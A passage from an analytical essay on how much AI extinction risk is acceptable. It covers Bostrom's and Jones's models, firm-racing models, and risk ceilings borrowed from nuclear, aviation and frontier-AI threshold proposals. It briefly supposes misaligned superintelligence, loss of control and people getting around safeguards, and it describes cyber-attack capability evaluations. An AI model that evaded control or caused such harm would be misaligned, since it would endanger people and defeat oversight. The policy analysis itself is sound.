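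A temporary pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people who control deployment are always healthy and not very old, they may prefer to wait a few more decades. By then, others will have replaced them and will have their own reasons to delay.

He finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which the leading company uses up its own lead. This needs no new enforcement authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks companies lead by only a few months, while the best pause in his model is often 1.3 years. A government could impose a longer pause, but with a greater risk of militarising AI or never lifting the ban. If the United States and China were equally advanced in AI, they might both suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were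 idle.

The list has no probabilities, so it can't establish that a pause would do more harm than good. Hurrying could cause some of the same problems. A race to reach AGI, for example, could intensify competition between countries just as much as a campaign for a pause could. Bostrom acknowledges that such a campaign might have good effects, including more money for safety work, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

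### The dispute over the 97% limit

According to a footnote in the paper, the launch risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One forum commenter thought this undermined much of the argument. Under this definition, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The commenter found killing 97% for certain plainly horrible, and the gamble even worse for anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival, because the first option would at least leave about 240 million survivors.

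The reply is that the model only calculates when a launch would increase average life expectancy. It isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and a decision-maker may have other reasons to refuse. I think this answers the objection well, but Bostrom invites the misunderstanding by labeling these limits "acceptable AI-risk" and writing in his abstract that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting".

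Average life expectancy also doesn't capture a moral difference between the two cases. In the gamble, everyone could have the same chance of a long life, whereas in the certain killing, some people die for the benefit of others. Someone could reasonably accept the gamble and reject the killing, but this defence works only if everyone would share in the benefits.

In his conclusions, Bostrom argues that the tolerable chance of launching a misaligned superintelligence could be higher than 97%, and perhaps as high as 100%, because such a system might not kill everybody. For risks this high to be acceptable, the survivors would also need to live for about 1,400 years. People whom a misaligned AI spared but left to die at the usual age would gain nothing from the launch.

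The models also treat a failed launch as no worse than death. Several readers objected that a misaligned AI, or a small group controlling an aligned one, could keep people alive in terrible conditions. If half of all failures led to 1,400 years as bad as the successful outcome would be good, the 97% limit would fall to about 65%. If such outcomes were much rarer, they would make little difference to the limit unless they were also much worse.

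### Future people and the wish that the world should not end

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom criticises Bostrom's paper more broadly in *Full speed ahead!*. He accepts that an aligned superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives, but finds the policy the calculations favour reckless. In his view, the restriction to existing people is a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom promote an early launch while saying he is only exploring one moral view. Haggstrom argues that a writer is responsible for which questions he studies first, especially when there may not be time for the others.

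The choice of moral view largely determines the answer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work reduces it by 5% a year. The undiscounted model recommends launching after about nine years, when the risk is 32%, which gives people alive today an average of 774 more years of life. If they waited 50 years, the risk would fall to about 4%, but their average would drop to about 414 years because most of them would die before the launch. The early launch is much better for people alive today but much worse for humanity's survival, unless waiting 50 years carries a large extinction risk of its own.

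Even modest concern for future people could justify a longer wait. One reader adjusted the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, this sacrifice would let them wait almost 20 years instead of nine. Their life expectancy would fall from about 910 years to about 820, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

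In his introduction to the forum version, Bostrom stresses that other factors would affect the best date all things considered. In the discussion that followed, he said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. He also thought that governments in practice come closer to helping their current citizens than to counting all possible future people equally. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Both points seem right, and together they suggest a limit somewhere between his and Binder's.

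People alive today may also want things that life expectancy doesn't measure. Many want their families to have descendants, or simply want the world not to end. Haggstrom expects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in order to live to 1,000. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches a superintelligence. His guess about the 1% risk isn't survey evidence, and people might change their minds about such a strange offer after thinking about it. But if they didn't, anyone claiming to act in their interests would need a good reason to ignore their view.

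The go/no-go model can include this wish. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as V extra years of her own life, and that humanity would survive if nobody launched superintelligence. Launching is then better for her if

(1 − r) × (1,400 + V) > 40 + V.

If V is 40 years, the limit only falls from 97% to 94%, because the possible gain is so large. It falls to 49% if V is 1,400 years and to about 12% if V is 10,000 years. The result also depends on how much she wants a very long life. If a successful launch would give her only 60 years instead of 40, valuing humanity's survival at 40 years would lower the limit from 33% to 20%.

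## Weighing extinction risk against economic growth

People hope AI will make them richer as well as help them live longer, and economists have asked how much risk of extinction faster growth would justify. In their models, a planner decides for everyone and tries to maximize total well-being. Running advanced AI makes the economy grow faster, but each year it might kill everybody.

### How long to run the AI

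In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) models a planner who chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g and humanity faces a yearly extinction risk h. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−hT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that consumption then stays constant forever.

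Running the AI a little longer makes the survivors a little richer but puts everyone's life at slightly greater risk. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. If u(c) is the well-being a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from one more dollar, this value is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The planner should keep the AI running as long as

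h × v(c) < g.

A year of life in the United States is usually valued at about $250,000, and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, the highest yearly extinction risk worth accepting at today's living standards is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7%.

Jones chose 10%, five times the normal American growth rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He made up two figures for the yearly risk. At 2%, the planner never switches the AI on. At 1%, the planner runs it until people are so rich that v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how well-being rises with consumption, for which Jones uses a standard formula:

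u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ).

Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. When γ is 1, log c replaces the second term. Bostrom's γ of 0.26 isn't comparable to this one, because he applied it to years of life. The table gives Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1%.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total extinction risk |
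|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

### Why growth can't pay for much risk

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards, which is roughly the gap between the least developed countries and the United States.

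When γ is 2, a person's well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is her consumption relative to that of an average American today. The average American's well-being is therefore 6, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7. Even if she would otherwise never get any richer, she shouldn't accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death in exchange for unlimited consumption.

In practice, people would get richer even without AI, so Jones's second model assumes that consumption would grow at 2% a year without it. The planner has to deploy AI permanently or never, and deployment carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Ordinary growth would eventually provide about half of the benefit of infinite wealth, after discounting, so the acceptable risk falls from 14% to about 7%. If γ is 3, the acceptable risk is 2.6%. If γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction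 to make everyone infinitely rich. Jones finds this unappealing, and I agree that it counts against using such a low γ.

These figures are for an average American. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much has a v of 2.5 and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for the same 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only about 0.8%. By this reasoning, the owners of AI companies should be among the most cautious people. If they aren't, they presumably think the risk is lower or want something from AI that they can't already buy.

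### When AI also saves lives

One such thing is a longer life. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year without AI and considers an AI that halves this rate. The next table shows the highest one-time extinction risk the planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
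| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Halving the death rate justifies a far higher extinction risk than making people infinitely rich, at least when γ is 2 or 3. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption because each brings a full year's well-being. In Jones's model, discounting and deaths together reduce the weight of the future by 2% a year. Halving the deaths lowers that to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more and would justify a 25% risk even without economic growth. Bostrom's high limits on acceptable risk also come mainly from lower mortality.

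A planner who discounts the future less has more to lose from extinction. With less discounting, the limit for γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't reduce deaths, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%. The model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that the limit can be high even without permanent population growth. If a fixed number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespans doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being without discounting would accept a risk of up to 50%.

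Both results assume that lifespans would never increase without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate in a century, AI would only bring that improvement forward by a hundred years, which is a tiny part of a very long future. Someone who cares about that future would then have little reason to accept a 50% risk, let alone 91%.

Jones acknowledges that it might be better to delay AI until it is safer. Adding this option to his model greatly lowers the acceptable risk for a launch today. Suppose γ is 2, safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, and nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. If AI's only benefit is to raise growth to 10%, each year of delay reduces the value of a successful launch by about 0.2%, and the acceptable risk falls from 4.9% to about 1.6%. A planner whose AI carries a 4% risk would wait about eleven years, until the risk had fallen to 1.3%. If AI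 would also halve the death rate, the acceptable risk falls from 29% to about 5.5%.

These limits may still be too high. Jones's model, like Bostrom's, treats a chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of the same share of the population. Jones notes that many people would want to be more careful.

### Paying to reduce the risk

The planner could also spend money on making AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and starts by comparing it with Covid-19. Americans responded to the disease, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, by limiting their economic activity, and gave up nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so similar spending might make sense. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount for Covid, and he notes that the pandemic was fairly short.

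American government agencies value a life at around $10 million. A person should therefore be willing to pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much she should spend depends on how much the money would reduce the risk.

In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending could lower this risk to 0.5% at most, and spending one full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

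Jones then ran 10 million simulations. He drew the initial risk from between 0 and 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from between 0 and 100%, and the value of a life from between $5 million and $15 million. He also varied the length of the period and the effectiveness of spending. In 65% of the runs, the planner should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, even if future generations count for nothing. In 33%, the planner should spend nothing, usually because the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the runs. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%, and 87% of the runs call for spending at least 1%.

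I think these results are too high. With GDP per person at $85,000, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending reduces the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to include only one year's cost. If it included all ten, the best policy in the main case would be to spend nothing, and spending would be optimal in far fewer of the simulations.

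The basic argument still holds after this correction if the risk is higher. With a 5% risk, the low end of AI researchers' median estimates, and Jones's other assumptions unchanged, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. Optimal spending is at least 1% once the risk reaches about 2.5%. If the planner also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, even a 1% risk justifies spending almost 3% of GDP.

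The effectiveness of the spending is the hardest number to defend. Nobody knows how much of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove, and if funding rose suddenly, good researchers and useful projects might run out long before that much was spent.

### Can faster growth make humanity safer?

Jones's planner trades growth against safety, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth usually improves humanity's chances in the long run. They first suppose that the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Let A be the level of technology, h(A) the hazard at that level, and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances. The total hazard over all time is then

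∫ h(A) / Ȧ dA.

Humanity has to pass through every level of technology, and faster growth shortens the time spent at each. Suppose the world is 50 years away from safety and faces a 0.5% risk of extinction each year until then. Its chance of survival is about 78%. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 25 years and the chance of survival would be about 88%. Faster growth could raise the annual risk for a while, because the world would reach the most dangerous technologies sooner, and still lower the total risk.

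This works only if the total hazard is finite, as in Ord's example of a steadily shrinking risk. Halving the hazard each time the elapsed time doubles isn't enough to keep the total finite, but cutting it by three quarters is. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of growth makes no difference. Stopping growth doesn't help either, since it leaves the hazard constant.

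Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard to fall because richer societies will spend more on safety, as Aschenbrenner argued in 2020. This follows from Jones's point about γ, since extra consumption matters less to people as they become richer. People who expect to be much richer soon also have more reason to be careful now.

The argument applies to speeding up all technology together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. In their example, new technology always adds danger, while separate safety measures improve over time, however fast technology advances. The hazard at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is certain.

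A race to build AI could easily resemble this example. If alignment research mostly needs time, as in Binder's model, then speeding up AI without speeding up alignment makes things worse. If AI can do alignment research, the two might advance together, but only if its research is reliable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore make a better case for faster growth in general than for faster AI.

### Waiting to learn

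Another reason to go slowly is that people may learn how harmful a technology is before they depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman explore this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). As Jones summarises their result, it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large costs and benefits if the costs are irreversible.

A simple example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a technology is equally likely to bring $10 trillion of benefits or $8 trillion of damage. Adopting it now is worth $1 trillion on average. If a year's delay would cost $2 trillion of the benefits but reveal whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, waiting is worth $4 trillion, because society would adopt it only if it was beneficial. If society could instead adopt it now and reverse any damage for $1 trillion, adopting now would be worth $4.5 trillion, so there would be no reason to wait.

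Extinction is irreversible, so the argument for caution is strong if waiting provides information about AI's dangers. But researchers learn a lot about those dangers by using AI, so a complete halt might teach them less than slow, limited adoption would.

To justify delay, the value of learning must also outweigh the danger of waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest when most of the hazard comes from existing technology, because delay prolongs that hazard. If most of the hazard would come from adopting the new technology, delay avoids it, and Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning applies.

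### How much risk competing firms would take

AI companies have less reason to be careful than a planner does, even without competition. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that care only about profit and are developing a technology that might permanently end all profits. A monopolist continues development until the yearly hazard equals the proportional growth in profit from developing further. If that growth is 10%, it accepts a hazard of up to 10% a year.

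For the same growth in consumption, Jones's planner would accept a yearly risk of only 1.7%. On these numbers, a profit-maximising monopolist would take about six times as much risk. The difference arises because people value their lives at more than the money they will spend, whereas a firm that disappears loses only its profits. The ratio would be smaller if consumption grew faster than profits, or if the firm's managers took their own survival into account.

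Competition can widen this gap. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

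Firms race because staying out wouldn't protect them from a disaster (UChicago Harris, 2026). Suppose a firm values a safe victory at 10 and a disaster at −20, whoever causes it, and any winner has a 40% chance of causing one. Winning is then worth −2 to the firm on average, but letting a rival win is worth −8, so a firm that can't stop the race would rather win it.

In the model, limiting each firm's computing power always delays AGI, but when there are few firms it may also leave them with less to spend on safety. Promises to go slowly can help if rivals believe them, and a cautious public project can help if it leads private firms to be more careful.

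*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its model, competitors always deploy AGI earlier than a planner would, and the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't lead them to delay. The loss to society grows with the severity of the catastrophe and shrinks as safety research nears completion.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), fear of disaster can restrain competing firms. Two firms can speed up or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower pace. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. If the hazard is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and they keep pace with safety knowledge. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The result probably differs from that of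 *Strategic Preemption* because the prize is different. Firms racing for a decisive advantage gain little from being able to respond later, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms compete for continuing profits and can react if a rival speeds up.

Even so, two evenly matched firms do better by pacing than by racing only if the hazard is at least as large as the extra profit growth from racing. If racing would increase their profits by 20% a year and pacing by 10%, both would prefer to race at any hazard below 10% a year. That threshold is again about six times the hazard Jones's planner would accept for the same extra growth in consumption.

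Firms also need to know what their rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, two rational firms that see each other stop immediately may go little further than a monopolist would. If they find out only after a long delay, they may race until there is a disaster, and if they trust each other too little, they always do. More transparency usually helps, but with moderate trust it can backfire at first, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

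Some firms may also hold back for selfish reasons. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a firm may delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience, although a large first-mover advantage can still cause a race. This kind of caution wouldn't protect anyone from the first firm's mistakes. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes an agreement to slow down harder to sustain.

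## Fixed risk ceilings from other dangerous industries

In the models of Binder, Bostrom and Jones, the highest risk worth accepting ranges from about 1% to more than 90%, depending on whose interests count and what AI would bring. Some people think this is the wrong kind of calculation. They think AI should meet a standard similar to the one for nuclear plants and airliners, which must keep their risks below fixed limits, whatever its benefits.

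### How regulators set the limits

In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures per plant-year, but they are limits on one person's chance of dying in a year. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also expresses individual risk as a person's chance of dying in a year in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that hold dangerous chemicals.

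Between the two levels, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They have to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. For example, if a regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, an operator should probably pay £3 million for a filter that would prevent one death, but needn't pay £100 million.

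The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes its nuclear accident targets as reference levels rather than legal limits, and traces them to policy statements and arguments at public inquiries. After an inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish its thinking on risk. According to ONR, HSE's resulting 1988 paper judged what was tolerable by comparison with other risks that society bears in return for benefits. Requiring AI to meet nuclear standards regardless of its benefits would therefore be stricter than the reasoning behind those standards.

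In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from past records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of those accidents caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident from system faults per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so they limited each to a hundredth of that rate.

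### Why limits tighten as deaths rise

A limit on individual risk doesn't account for whether people die in many small accidents or one enormous one. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everybody, each person's risk would be exactly at the British limit. Each person's risk would be the same if AI killed 800,000 people a year in separate accidents, but humanity would survive those.

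Regulators therefore also consider societal risk, the chance of many deaths at once. They often plot accidents on an F/N diagram, which shows how frequently accidents kill at least a given number of people. The limit slopes downwards, so an accident that would kill ten times as many people must be at least ten times as rare. ONR applies a similar principle to radiation doses. For accidents that a plant's design must withstand, the basic limit on the dose to anyone on the site is 20 millisieverts if the initial fault is more likely than 1 in 1,000 a year, and 500 millisieverts if it is less likely than 1 in 10,000 a year.

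A large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy whole communities, so it may do more harm than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. Legal guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says judgments of gross disproportion should consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But HSE's guidance for chemical sites says its current policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk.

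Suppose a regulator tolerates an accident that kills 50 people at most once in 5,000 years. Human extinction would kill eight billion people, 160 million times as many. If the tolerated probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the risk of extinction must be below 1 in 800 billion per year. If it falls with the square of the number of deaths, the limit is about 1 in 130 billion billion per year.

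Neither limit is much use as a standard. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction, from asteroids, volcanoes and the like, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or roughly one in a million a year. That is 800,000 times the more lenient limit. An AI that removed half of this natural risk and added a risk of one in a billion a year would make humanity safer, yet its added risk would be 800 times the limit. The calculation also takes a rule made for accidents that leave a functioning society and applies it far outside those cases. But the tightening does suggest that a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction would be far too high by the standards of these industries.

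### Numbers proposed for AI

In a comment on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2025, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell asked AI companies to prove that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million. He said this was in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors, and complained that companies admit to risks as high as one in three. His limit is a hundred times lower than the British level for a broadly acceptable individual risk. It would still allow an average of 80 deaths a year if losing control meant extinction, so it is much more lenient than the extrapolation from 50 deaths.

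An older limit comes from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would not have gone ahead if the chance had been more than about three in a million. According to Buck, the calculated chance was slightly lower. The first test took place in July 1945. Some retellings give the limit as one in three million.

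*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and co-authors, named the "Compton constant" after this episode. The paper defines it as the probability that a race to AGI ends with humanity losing control of the Earth, and puts it above 90%. The constant is an estimate of the danger, whereas Compton's three in a million was a limit on it. Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the constant for their own systems because he hopes agreement on a high figure would create the political will for common safety rules.

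| Standard | Highest acceptable risk | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear, upper level | 1 in 10,000 a year | One person's risk of death |
| British nuclear, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million a year | One person's risk of death |
| American aviation | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | Each catastrophic failure |
| Compton, as Buck reported him | About 3 in 1 million, once | Igniting the atmosphere |
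| Russell | 1 in 100 million a year | Losing control of AI |

Compton's limit is more than 3,000 times lower than the 1% that Binder's model accepts in its main example. But Compton's colleagues could use known physics to calculate whether the reaction would sustain itself. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do, so a company can't use a similar calculation to show that its system meets such a limit.

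### Turning a risk limit into a test

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made the first full case for applying explicit risk limits to advanced AI. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, whereas a capability threshold is the level of ability at which an AI's developer must add safeguards or stop.

They consider risk thresholds more principled because harm is what people ultimately want to avoid. A common measure of harm also helps a company decide whether its next million dollars would do more good in cybersecurity or in preventing biological attacks. The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. A company that wants to launch could also choose assumptions that lower its estimate.

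Koessler and her co-authors therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the limit on how much AI may add to the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that twenty groups a year would attempt such an attack, and that a system that passes a particular test would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. Releasing that system without safeguards would add a risk of about 2% a year, which is 200 times the limit. A company can then make passing the test its capability threshold, and require safeguards that stop 99.5% of attempts before it releases any system that passes.

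Running the test is far easier for the company than estimating the risk of every new system. But if the number of hostile groups doubles, a system can exceed the risk limit without any change in its abilities. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for neglecting such outside conditions. They also note that thresholds based on performance miss some harms entirely, such as harm to fundamental rights.

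### Tiers, budgets and safety margins

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more detailed system after a meeting of experts at Oxford. Developers would sort each AI into a tier according to its expected harm, and each tier would have safeguards chosen in advance. They would repeat the assessment from before training until after release, because new tools or new criminals can make an old system more dangerous.

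One version of a fixed risk ceiling would let a company choose any combination of safeguards that brought the risk down to an acceptable level, which would reward it for finding cheaper ones. Another version would have a regulator require particular safeguards regardless of cost, which may be wiser while nobody knows how well most of them work. A very capable system might be unacceptable under either version if users or thieves can remove its safeguards.

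The proposal also includes a safety buffer for measurement error. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the estimate could be ten times too low, the company should launch only if its estimate is below 1 in 100,000. Caputo and colleagues want larger buffers for higher tiers. This sensible rule becomes very demanding for extinction, where estimates can differ by a factor of thousands.

They also point out that the risk society accepts is the total from all AI companies. If ten companies each reached a limit of 1 in 10,000, the total risk would be about 1 in 1,000. A regulator could instead divide one total limit among the companies, as aviation regulators divided theirs among possible failures. *CENTRY* (2026) applies the same idea within a single AI system by setting a limit on each component's contribution to the risk.

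This works best for familiar dangers such as cybercrime, where there are records of past attacks. Caputo and colleagues think the severity of losing control of AI is hard to estimate, and recommend using detailed scenarios when risks can't be quantified. Scenarios can help a developer recognise a danger, but they can't show that the yearly risk is below one in 100 million.

### Proposed common thresholds

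Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to produce minimum thresholds that outsiders could check at every company. For deliberate misuse, they start from the expected yearly harm of each kind of attack:

expected harm = N × P × h.

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. The calculation subtracts the harm that would occur without AI, adds up the harm from the different kinds of attack, and adjusts the total for how widely the developer releases the system.

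They assume that cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year and estimate that public access to a system as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. They compare this with $1 billion, the damage from a single incident that counts as catastrophic under California law. To stay below that level, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would allow.

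The comparison is loose, as the researchers acknowledge, because most of the $68 billion comes from many small crimes. The estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders and depends heavily on the researchers' guesses. But even if defenders cancelled all the extra harm from low-skilled crime, about $18 billion would remain.

The proposed cyber threshold doesn't depend on these dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its AI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network even once within a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had done so. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten, though an earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview found only three successes. OpenAI's rules required extra safeguards for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's policy had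 no cyber threshold.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero, so that a single lucky run can't determine the result. But the lower end of the interval they chose is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky run is still enough. The test can also easily miss a dangerous system, since an AI that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time.

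For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a threshold. Sophisticated modern attacks are too rare to check estimates against, and no existing test is all of hard enough, widely validated and representative of the whole process. They would eventually like a trigger based on how much AI raises the chance of success at the practical stages that now stop most people, rather than on how well it answers questions.

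Their threshold for AI that does AI research is based on the speed of progress rather than on harm. It applies when AI makes progress run at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. They derived this by comparing OpenAI's rule, which refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, with Anthropic's, which refers to twice the earlier rate over a year. Three months at five times the normal speed and a year at twice the speed both give a year's worth of extra progress.

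Mythos Preview didn't reach the common threshold. Since the previous November, Anthropic's models had improved by about 44 points a year on an index of AI capabilities, 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16. If that pace continued for a year and AI was the cause, it would exceed Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but not reach the common threshold. A minimum chosen so that every company can accept it may take effect rather late.

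Crossing one of these thresholds means a developer has to do more to keep its system safe. None of them sets a ceiling on the risk of extinction, so somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What companies and the EU require

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They have mostly set capability thresholds. For example, OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold covers models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and its "Critical" threshold covers models that can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify.

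Some companies treat a threshold as a reason to stop, while others add safeguards and continue. Ziosi and colleagues found that company policies often have no safety margin and rarely explain how to combine different risks. A system could be just within the limit for each category of risk and still be unacceptably dangerous overall.

A company can also change its own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic describes safety as a collective action problem because the total risk depends on several developers. That is true, but the new policy offers the least protection when competition is closest, which is when racing is most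 dangerous in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to set criteria in advance for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and to go ahead only if it is. They also have to leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's abilities, people can get around safeguards, and a model can become more capable after its assessment. But the code doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe, so two companies could follow it while accepting very different levels of risk. The American aviation regulator, by contrast, sets one standard for all manufacturers.

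### How small marginal risks add up

Several companies also judge their systems by marginal risk, the amount a new system adds to a baseline. Google DeepMind's policy, for instance, allows the company to consider how much risk a system adds relative to competitors' systems. This measure is attractive for misuse because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues, a model that only helps people do what they can already do cheaply with other tools adds very little danger.

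If a standard limits each increase in risk relative to the current level, the total risk can compound. Suppose AI carries a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and a regulator allows any release that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. Four companies each release three models a year, and each release raises the risk by the full tenth. The yearly risk is about 0.3% after one year, 1% after two, and 3.1% after three. Every release met the standard, but the yearly risk is 31 times as high as at the start.

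Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise warns that using existing models as the baseline could make the total risk grow exponentially, and that this policy is especially bad for models anybody can download.

Koessler and her co-authors recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. An absolute limit on each increase slows the growth in risk. If each release could add no more than 0.01 percentage points, the risk in the example would reach 0.46% after three years. To stop the risk from growing indefinitely, a regulator also has to limit the total risk.

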